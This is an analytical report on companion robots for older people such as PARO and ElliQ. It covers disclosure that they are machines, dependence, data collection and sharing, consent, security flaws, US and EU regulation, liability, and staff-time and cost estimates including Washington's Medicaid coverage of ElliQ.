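The simplest safeguard against deception is for staff to introduce PARO as a robot, as one care worker in Wang's review did by pointing out the sensors in its whiskers. This need not spoil residents' pleasure. In Singapore, 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried a talking chatbot with a cartoon face, and those who found it more humanlike were less inclined to use it, according to Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026). Participants preferred a chatbot that felt genuine and responsive. But this was a correlation in a single study, which measured intentions to use a chatbot, not responses to a robot like PARO. A better test would introduce PARO as a robot to half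 of a group of residents and without comment to the other half, then compare their pleasure and distress. If the residents who were told fared as well as the others, there would be no reason to maintain the illusion that PARO is alive.

Telling someone that the seal is a robot has limited value if they will forget it within minutes, and repeated reminders would be more like a memory test than a kindness. A reasonable rule is to tell the person at the start, answer truthfully if they ask, and correct them gently if believing the seal is alive upsets them, for example if they refuse lunch in order to feed it.

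Time limits may target the wrong thing. In the Guangzhou survey, dependence was associated with loneliness but not clearly with frequency of use, so a cap on minutes could frustrate a cheerful frequent user and miss an unhappy person who uses the robot only occasionally. Chen and colleagues suggest reminders and stopping options that the user controls, and recommend asking whether a person feels distressed when the AI is unavailable. A family could also put the robot away for one planned day a week, and would soon learn how much its absence upsets the user. Setting the robot to fall silent when visitors arrive would protect human contact more directly than a daily limit.

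The robot's removal is the easiest part to plan, because the end date of a study or rental contract is known in advance. Van Maris and colleagues gave each participant a photograph of the participant with Pepper, and contact details in case they wanted to see it again. They considered it unethical to study attachment without offering this chance. For software companions, Alcívar Ponce and colleagues suggest advance notice of major changes and a way to export past conversations. A buyer of a companion robot can ask for both in the contract, and should also ask which functions will still work if the company's servers close.

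A care home should tell the resident more than once that the robot is being removed, in words she can follow, and let her say goodbye if she wants to. It should also replace whatever the robot provided before taking the robot away. For the Canadian resident who liked seeing people through the robot, that might have meant a tablet on a stand and a member of staff to answer the first few calls.

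## What do the robots record, and which rules apply to them?

A robot that starts conversations has to sense who is in the room, and one that remembers its user has to store what the user tells it. PARO, a robotic seal, works without an internet connection, so its maker receives no record of who stroked it. ElliQ, a lamp-like companion robot, needs Wi-Fi and sends its maker much of the data from its interactions with the user.

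### From the living room to the cloud

When users register for the ElliQ robot, they supply their address, date of birth, payment details and some health conditions, as well as information about their family members and living situation, according to Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025). The company says the robot has four microphones, two cameras and a temperature sensor. The microphones and cameras monitor the room, and a ring of light shows that the microphone is on.

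The company then collects the content of her conversations, which may include text, audio and video, and records when and where she used the robot. It also collects what she reports about her sleep, meals, medication and blood pressure. With her explicit consent, it can get information from her doctor.

Intuition Robotics gives a more reassuring account on its website than in its privacy policy. It says that when idle, ElliQ listens only for its name and records nothing, and that its cameras work as motion detectors except during video calls and selfies. Both accounts can be true, because a privacy policy covers what a company may do as well as what it does now. But The Robot Report describes a newer function in which ElliQ uses its camera to assess balance and fall risk, which requires more than motion detection.

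The data go to cloud storage run by outside suppliers. These are the main ways they can travel further:

| Recipient | When they can receive data |
|---|---|
| Family or a carer | The user names them as contacts. They can then receive health information relevant to their role |
| Doctors and linked services | The user connects them, for example so that a carer can see her medication routine |
| Technical suppliers | They need the data to run the service. Some may also use them for their own purposes, after notice |
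| Research partners | The user has accepted the terms |
| Police and courts | They make a legal demand, possibly without the user's knowledge |
| Anyone, in an emergency | The company believes that sharing will protect someone, though it has no duty to share |
| A buyer of the company | The data transfer with the business, and the company notifies users |

Broadbent and colleagues, for example, were research partners who analysed data from people who had received ElliQ through public and health programmes. They relied on the consent in the privacy policy and terms. Someone who accepted those terms to get a free robot may not have realised they were also agreeing to take part in research.

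The company's code of ethics, reproduced by Berlinger and colleagues, is stricter than its policy. In it, the company promises to share data only with "explicit and specific permission from the user". The developers considered whether a relative who pays for the robot should have a claim on the data, and decided that the user should control it. That is the right default, but users formally accept the policy and terms, not the code.

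The website also describes the company as "HIPAA compliant", referring to the US health privacy law. Under the policy, ElliQ is not subject to HIPAA, but the company makes its "best reasonable efforts" to follow it voluntarily. A user whose data leaked could not rely on HIPAA's regulator, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises.

### People who did not or cannot agree

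The user accepts the policy, but the microphones may also pick up her sister, her cleaner and her home nurse, who have not accepted it. A light ring is weak notice for someone who does not know what it means. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Terms of Use* (2023) requires the user to cover the company's costs if she violates another person's privacy rights. On paper, an 85-year-old could therefore owe legal fees because of what a visitor said in her kitchen. The company's design rule that ElliQ should not discuss medication in front of guests protects the user's privacy but not her visitors'.

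Zhong and Schmiedel point out that care-home residents may disclose information about their relatives, who can lose privacy without being present. They also describe a study that asked carers and medical staff about a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. When the person asked the robot to stop, medical staff leaned towards respecting the request, while carers saw the observation as part of their duty. The researchers responded with software that analyses the position of the person's joints without storing the pictures. This removes most of the conflict, so it is better than asking either group to give way.

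Who holds the data also affects whether people will use a robot. In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), participants in community discussions would not use a wellbeing robot if their employer could see the data, but they trusted a health-care provider more.

Intuition Robotics does not design ElliQ for people with severe cognitive impairment, and its terms require users to have the judgement to decide whether to use it. But a user who understood the terms at first may later develop dementia. The company says it will consider refunds for people who can no longer use the robot, but it does not describe any check on whether users still understand what the robot collects. It generally treats someone with legal authority over the user's health decisions as if they were the user. A family should arrange that authority early, and review the robot's sharing settings when a doctor diagnoses dementia.

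### When the owner dies

Clara Xie, a University of Calgary doctoral student working at the University of Manitoba, is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot's data after its owner dies (Sweatman, 2026, *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*). "We don't know the answers," she told the newspaper. The study had not reported results by October 2026.

ElliQ's policy does not mention death. The subscription renews monthly until somebody cancels it, and the family must then return the robot, which the company only lends, or pay $1,500. The company keeps personal information for at least six years after someone stops using the service, so a factory reset before return probably clears only the device, although the older 2023 terms describe it as permanently deleting the user's data. A user can have the stored copy deleted by withdrawing her consent and telling customer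 support, but it is unclear whether her executor can do the same.

General privacy law gives limited protection to people's data after they die. In the US, HIPAA protects a hospital's records for 50 years after a patient's death, but it does not cover the companion robot ElliQ. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to dead people, although member states may make their own rules. France, for example, lets people leave instructions about what happens to their data after death.

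*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) recommends planning how to delete or archive both the user's data and the models a robot has built from them. Neither option suits every case. ElliQ can record a user's life stories, which her children may treasure, but the same stories may include complaints about those children or a diagnosis she kept from them. The user is the best person to decide what to pass on, so the robot's maker should ask her during setup, and again each year, who should receive her stories and what to erase. *Responsible Personalisation* also suggests that robots should forget selectively while in use, which would leave less to delete or archive at the end.

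### Security flaws

Researchers have repeatedly broken into social robots. In 2017 the security company IOActive reported about 50 flaws in robots from several makers, including NAO and Pepper, and a year later its researchers made a NAO demand a ransom. In 2020 McAfee found flaws in Temi, the wheeled robot later used for frailty tests in Barcelona, that could let an outsider spy on its video calls and steer it. Temi's maker fixed the flaws. IOActive and McAfee were demonstrating what an attacker could do, and neither reported harm to a patient. However, data from internet-connected toys have leaked. In 2017 the maker of CloudPets soft toys left about two million voice messages between children and their families on a database that anyone could open.

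Intuition Robotics aims to fix critical flaws in ElliQ within 30 days, medium and high ones within 90, and low ones within 180. Thirty days is a long time to leave a camera in someone's home exposed, so a buyer should ask whether the company would switch off the affected function until the flaw is fixed. The buyer should also ask how many years the company will supply security updates.

### Two robots under US device law

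Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention from the maker's claims and the product's design, so two similar robots can fall under different rules.

PARO's maker states a medical purpose for the robotic seal. The official device record, AccessGUDID's *PARO Robot* (2020), describes it as a biofeedback device for pain, anxiety, depression, sleep problems, agitation and wandering, and for rehabilitation of speech, swallowing and fine movement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Biofeedback device* (2025) defines such a device as an instrument that turns a patient's physiological state, such as muscle activity or skin temperature, into a signal so that the patient can learn to control that state. PARO fits this definition loosely, because it responds to stroking and sound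 rather than to the patient's physiological state.

Biofeedback devices are in Class II. A maker normally has to notify the FDA before selling one and show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. Battery-powered prescription devices for relaxation training and muscle re-education are exempt from this notification. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists substantial equivalence decisions for other companies' biofeedback devices, but PARO's record has no notification number. It is unclear whether PARO's maker used the exemption, and the uses in the record go well beyond relaxation.

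Neither route requires a trial comparing the robot with a plush seal. PARO got its Class II medical device classification in 2009, eight years before the Australian trial that made this comparison, so a care home should not treat the classification as proof that PARO reduces agitation.

Intuition Robotics makes no medical claim for ElliQ. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it has no connection to treating or preventing disease. The FDA generally does not enforce device rules against other low-risk wellness products, including physical ones. To see how the stated purpose changes the evidence, suppose that the maker of a companion robot like ElliQ chose among these claims:

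1. **"It keeps you company."** This is not a medical claim, and the maker does not need to give the FDA any evidence.
2. **"It helps you manage stress."** The FDA counts this as wellness, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026).
3. **"It encourages walking, which may help you live well with diabetes."** The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that this can still be wellness if the link between the habit and the condition is well established.
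4. **"It treats depression."** The robot is now a medical device. Without a similar device already on the market, its maker would probably need clinical trials.

The same hardware and software could therefore need either no evidence for the FDA or several years of trials, depending on what the maker claims. This gives makers a reason to stay with the first three claims, which helps explain why companion robots reach thousands of homes before anyone runs a randomised trial.

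ElliQ's fall-risk assessment is closer to the line between a wellness product and a medical device, since a poor result could send someone to a doctor. National Law Review describes an FDA letter showing that a company's claims and presentation can turn a wellness product into a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA's guidance does not specifically address products that use AI. It is therefore unclear how the guidance applies to a robot that runs on a language model.

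The maker of a consumer product must report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have evidence for their advertising. The FTC requirement covers a claim such as "a 95% reduction in loneliness" even though the FDA has no role.

### The position in Europe

EU law also starts from the maker's stated purpose, but several laws can apply to the same robot.

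| Law | What it means for a social robot | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) | Applies if the maker states a medical purpose. Even the lowest-risk devices need a clinical evaluation, and outside bodies assess those of higher risk | In application since May 2021, with extra time for some older devices |
| Machinery rules | Cover robots that count as machinery. The new version adds psychological stress from working with a machine, and protection against tampering | The 2006 directive applies until Regulation 2023/1230 replaces it on 20 January 2027 |
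| AI Act (2024/1689) | Bans AI that exploits age or disability to distort behaviour harmfully. Makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | The ban dates from February 2025 and the duty to inform from August 2026 |
| GDPR (2016/679) | Requires a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, for using health data | In application since May 2018 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) | Makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and later must meet wider security requirements | Reporting began in September 2026, and the rest applies from December 2027 |

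A clinical evaluation can rely partly on published studies, so it does not always require a new trial. The AI Act adds stricter duties for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. These duties were originally due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028, so makers should check the current text.

The GDPR exempts purely household activity, so a woman does not break the law by owning a robot that overhears her neighbour. The exemption does not cover a company that processes the recording or a care home that puts a robot in its lounge. Before it starts recording, the home would normally have to decide on its legal ground, tell residents and visitors, and assess the risks.

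ISO 13482 is an international safety standard for personal care robots, published in 2014. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry people, but not medical devices. It focuses on physical hazards such as collisions, so it suits a wheeled robot like Pepper better than a tabletop one like ElliQ. Complying with it does not show that a robot gives safe advice or protects users' conversations. Compliance is voluntary, though it can help a maker show that a robot meets the machinery rules.

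### State laws on companion AI

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers AI that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. ElliQ seems to fit this description. The operator must remind users that they are not talking to a human, and must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service.

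California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and lets injured users sue. It exempts voice assistants on a speaker only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses, so the exemption probably does not cover companion robots.

The reminder should be easy for ElliQ, because its code of ethics already commits it to being open about what it is. The crisis procedure is harder. The 2023 terms, written before either law, include a warning that there may be nobody monitoring conversations in real time, and a waiver of claims over how the company handles emergencies. A waiver does not remove a duty imposed by a state, so the company still needs a working procedure.

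### Who answers for a failure

Suppose a wheeled robot in a care home runs into a resident after a software update, and she breaks her hip. The maker is responsible if the robot was defective, for example because the update made it miss low obstacles. The care home may also be responsible if it ignored the maker's warnings or left the robot running in a crowded corridor. The software supplier's responsibility is the least settled.

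The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. They can claim against the robot's maker and, if a defective component caused the harm, against the component's supplier, which could include the company behind a language model. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm. A care home that substantially modifies a robot can take on the maker's liability.

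In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot Character.AI to proceed, which suggests that the maker of a talking robot could face similar claims about the robot's design.

ElliQ's terms limit the company's liability to one dollar or three months of the fees the user has paid, whichever is higher. For people who got their robot free through a public programme, the limit could be one dollar. The terms apply only as far as the law permits, and New York law, which governs them, presumes that limits on damages for personal injury from consumer goods are unfair. A court might therefore set the limit aside after an injury, but would be more likely to uphold it if the loss were a deleted archive of life stories. A public agency that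 buys robots in bulk has more power than a single user to negotiate better terms, and should do so before it distributes the robots.

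## Do robots save staff time or money?

Supporters of care robots often make two claims at once: that a robot improves its user's wellbeing, and that it relieves staff who are in short supply. The shortage is real. Trainum and colleagues cite a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic in which 99% of American nursing homes were short of staff. In *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, the medical ethicist Joschka Haltaufderheide and colleagues (2023) call the pair of claims the "double-benefit argument", which runs roughly as follows:

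1. More people will need care for longer, and fewer people will be available to provide it, so care systems will run short of staff and money.
2. Robots and similar devices can provide some of this care with fewer resources.
3. Users will not be worse off, and may be better off.

The second and third steps are factual claims, so the researchers tested them against 39 reports published up to 2021, with 1,791 participants. They found some support for the third step, mostly for PARO, the robotic seal. For the second, they found no evidence that a device had relieved care workers of any task or that staff had used freed time for other care. They did not look at whether staff felt relieved.

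There is little evidence on whether robots save staff time, mostly because few studies have looked. Of the 69 studies that Trainum and colleagues reviewed, only 15 collected any data from staff, and only six tested robots meant to help staff with their tasks. A robot may have saved time in some of the other studies without anyone recording it.

One trial in Haltaufderheide's review points to a saving. Some of its 60 patients, who had all recently been in hospital with a chronic lung disease, received iRobi, a small talking robot. They kept to their medication and therapy better than those with standard care, and the researchers calculated a net cost benefit. The patients lived at home, alone or with a spouse, so the trial does not show whether such a robot would save staff time in a care home. The saving is less certain than the better adherence, because hospital stays are rare and expensive,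 and two or three could change the cost result of a trial this small.

### The work a robot adds

| Task | How much of it | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing the robot | A short introduction at every session | Research assistants in the Australian PARO trial |
| Guiding sessions | Half an hour, twice a week, for each group of five or six | Trained nurses in Norway |
| Charging | At least eight hours a day for LOVOT, the soft wheeled robot | No study described here timed this work |
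| Cleaning | About six minutes for each robot, plus drying | Researchers, and a care worker in one home |
| Repairs | Nine of the publications in Trainum's review name technical faults as a barrier | Telephone support and visiting technicians, for ElliQ |
| Reading reports | A weekly summary for each patient who shares one | Family doctors, for ElliQ |

Broadbent and colleagues say any programme using ElliQ, the lamp-like companion robot, has to provide the items in the last two rows, and they think doctors need to be paid for the reading.

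Researchers did much of the work of running the robots in the trials, so robots take more staff time in ordinary use than the trials suggest. A care home that buys PARO because of the Australian results also needs someone to carry the robotic seal to each resident and collect it 15 minutes later.

Telepresence is the clearest case of a robot sparing staff some work. In the five Canadian care homes that Hung and colleagues studied, relatives could start a video call and steer the robot themselves, so no care worker had to hold a tablet for the resident. This shifted the work to relatives, such as a daughter who wanted to do it from her own home. Staff and researchers still had to set up the robots and run training, and Hung and colleagues do not report how many hours anyone saved.

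Haltaufderheide and colleagues suggest that robots may change staff's work without reducing it. A care worker who used to sit with a resident would instead supervise both the resident and the robot.

### The evidence is better when staff are there

A robot saves staff time only if staff can do something else while it is in use, but robots tend to work best with a trained person present. This was the case in the Norwegian group sessions and in the Dutch autism therapy, where a therapist operated NAO and coached the parent. In Haltaufderheide's review, several PARO studies found more social contact in group sessions, while a study of individual sessions did not.

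Facilitated robot sessions can still use staff time well when they are run for groups. A nurse who spends half an hour with five residents and a robotic seal uses six minutes of staff time per resident, and the residents may also enjoy each other's company. But the saving comes from the group format, and she could save the same time by having the group look at old photographs. The robot is therefore only worth adding if it makes the session better.

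Leaving a resident alone with the robot seal can also be worthwhile when a care worker is busy with an emergency, because it takes almost no staff time and may bring the small gain in pleasure seen in the Australian trial. This is a much more modest benefit than solving a staff shortage.

### What PARO cost in the Australian trial

Mervin and colleagues (2018) calculated what the Australian PARO trial cost care providers. Over the ten weeks, PARO cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the switched-off seal, which they call a plush toy, cost $37.26 more (presumably in Australian dollars). They divided each extra cost by the improvement in agitation compared with usual care, measured in points on the staff questionnaire. A one-point improvement could mean that a resident shouts every week instead of every day.

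| | PARO | Switched-off seal |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per resident | $50.47 | $37.26 |
| Cost per point, as published | $13.01 | $12.85 |
| Improvement this implies | 3.88 points | 2.90 points |
| Improvement after statistical adjustment (Moyle and colleagues) | 1.89 points | 0.90 points |
| Cost per point using the adjusted improvement | $26.70 | $41.40 |

Mervin and colleagues concluded that the toy was slightly better value than PARO, and that both were cheap compared with group activities and sensory programmes. Haltaufderheide and colleagues describe PARO as "far less cost-effective" than the toy, but the published difference is 16 cents a point.

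Even that ranking is uncertain, because the published figures match the raw changes in agitation, and using the adjusted changes reverses the order (last row). None of the differences in agitation was statistically significant, so the true cost per point could be far higher, or there could be no improvement to pay for. The study therefore can't show which seal is better value for reducing agitation. A home that mainly wants residents to look at and talk to the seal has a better reason to pay for the working version, which had a clear advantage on those outcomes.

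The costs are low partly because they include little staff time. Each resident had up to 30 sessions, so PARO cost about $1.70 a session, which pays for only a few minutes of a care worker's time. The figure applies to homes where staff hand over the seal and leave. The gap of about $13 between the two seals also suggests that the researchers spread the robot's price over many residents or several years.

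### A yearly cost for one resident

A care home can estimate its own costs with a short calculation. This one uses American prices and five assumptions:

- PARO costs $6,000, roughly the price that press reports have given for years. It lasts five years and ten residents share it, which comes to $120 per resident per year.
- One-to-one sessions last 15 minutes, three times a week, as in Australia. Group sessions last 30 minutes, twice a week, as in Norway, with five residents.
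- Each session takes ten minutes of staff time on top of any guiding. Six of these are for cleaning, as Bradwell and colleagues measured, and four are a guess at the time needed to fetch, introduce and put away the seal.
- Staff time costs $35 to $48 an hour. This is what home care agencies in Washington State typically charge, according to WA Cares Fund (2026), the state's long-term care insurance scheme. A care home's own staff may cost less.
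- Training and repairs cost nothing, which is too optimistic.

| How the home uses PARO | Staff hours per resident per year | Total cost per resident per year |
|---|---|---|
| One to one, and the care worker leaves | 26 | $1,030 to $1,368 |
| One to one, and the care worker stays | 65 | $2,395 to $3,240 |
| In a group of five, with one care worker | 14 | $605 to $786 |

Staff time makes up most of the cost in every row. If PARO were free, the home would save $120 per resident, the price of about three hours of care. The robot's price therefore matters less than the staff time around each session. A home could save more by giving each resident her own toy, which staff would not have to disinfect between users.

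The first option pays for itself only if each 15-minute session frees about 11 minutes that a care worker would otherwise spend with that resident. This could happen with someone who needs constant attention, but most residents don't have a care worker beside them for most of the afternoon. The second option can never pay for itself by saving staff time, because the care worker is there throughout.

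The cheapest approach is to add PARO to a group that the home already runs, because the only extra costs are the ten minutes of staff time and the robot, about $240 to $290 per resident per year. Therapists in the Madrid nursing home similarly added robots to their existing sessions and found no consistent benefit.

A few hundred dollars a year for robot sessions that a resident enjoys may still be money well spent. Care homes also pay for music and gardens, which don't save staff time. But a home should count the robot as spending on residents' pleasure and not expect to recover the money through lower staff costs.

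### New York's ElliQ programme

New York's Office for the Aging began distributing ElliQ in 2022. Its programme is one of 15 that Broadbent and colleagues describe in the United States and Canada, which also include family clinics, visiting nurses and meal-delivery services. Some of the programmes paid for the service, and the older people paid nothing.

New York had no published trial to rely on. ElliQ's maker had tested the robot with about 200 people in California and Florida in 2018 and 2019 but did not publish the results in an academic journal.

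The programmes collected usage records and answers to ElliQ's own short questionnaire, which cannot show how much loneliness changed. The programmes are hard to compare because they did not all record the same information about their users, even basic demographics. Broadbent and colleagues do not report whether ElliQ affected hours of home care, doctor visits or nursing home admissions, which a state would need to know to work out whether the robot saves it money.

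### Washington State's Medicaid code

Washington has gone further by making ElliQ a regular benefit of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The robot's maker, Intuition Robotics, announced this in March 2026. In Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*, the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, called it the first full Medicaid reimbursement of a social robot in the country, with no cap on how many eligible people can enrol. According to ElliQ's page for applicants, users pay nothing, and residents of assisted living and adult family homes do not qualify.

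The state's own manual confirms part of this. *Roads to Community Living*, a chapter from Washington State's Department of Social and Health Services, covers a programme for people who have recently left a hospital or nursing home. It includes a "Smart Care Companion" service for clients who receive care at home, with its own payment code, and names ElliQ. The device is meant to prompt and remind people about daily tasks and health, and to help them take part in their community.

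A case manager orders the robot by filling in a form on an ElliQ web page and authorising the payment. The instructions for the service do not require any measure of loneliness, health or care hours before or after the robot arrives. The programme lasts 365 days after a person leaves the institution, so anyone who wants to keep the robot longer needs other funding.

The obvious source is Community First Choice, the larger of the two programmes in the company's announcement. Washington State DSHS's *Community First Choice (CFC)* (2025), the manual from four months earlier, does not list a companion robot among the programme's services. Its rules for ordinary assistive technology, such as a long-handled shoehorn or a tablet, are much stricter than the instructions for the Smart Care Companion:

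- a case manager must document a need that the item will meet
- the item must be the most cost-effective option that meets the need
- the client's yearly limit is $550, unless the state grants an exception
- the programme does not pay for subscriptions, or for items that are only for recreation

ElliQ would not qualify under these rules because it has a monthly subscription. A separate code solves that problem, but it also means nobody has to show that ElliQ is better value than a cheaper reminder device.

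Skuler credits the decision to a pilot in two rural counties. Fierce Healthcare reports that 95% of participants felt less lonely and that participants used ElliQ 60 times a day on average, but it does not give the number of participants or mention a comparison group. Participants also averaged 145 health-related and 130 wellness-related activities a year. If activities and daily uses were counted in comparable ways, only about one interaction in 80 was a health or wellness activity, and the rest were presumably conversation, music and games. Those may be worth having, but the service is officially meant to help with daily tasks and health.

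ElliQ's page for Washington case managers lists similar percentages, including 93% who say the robot helps reduce loneliness, but does not report who answered or how many.

Intuition Robotics also sells ElliQ to health insurers. Newer versions can ask the depression and anxiety screening questions that insurers want their members to answer, and can alert a clinician when someone's condition seems to change. Having the robot ask the questions could save a nurse a telephone call, which is one of the more believable ways for a robot to save staff time. But clinicians will have to follow up the alerts, and false alarms would waste their time.

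Skuler argues that even one more year of independence at home would make the robot worthwhile for the state. If ElliQ has this effect, it could save money even if few users benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the service costs $1,000 a year per user and that a year in a nursing home costs the state $60,000 more than care at home. ElliQ would then pay for itself if it kept one user in 60 at home for a year who would otherwise have spent it in a nursing home.

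An effect that small is almost impossible to detect without a very large trial. If 10 in every 100 people like these would otherwise enter a nursing home within a year, researchers would need about 4,700 people with ElliQ and 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A pilot in two counties could not have done so. A state programme with no cap might eventually reach those numbers. Washington already pays for its clients' care, so it should know which of them enter nursing homes.
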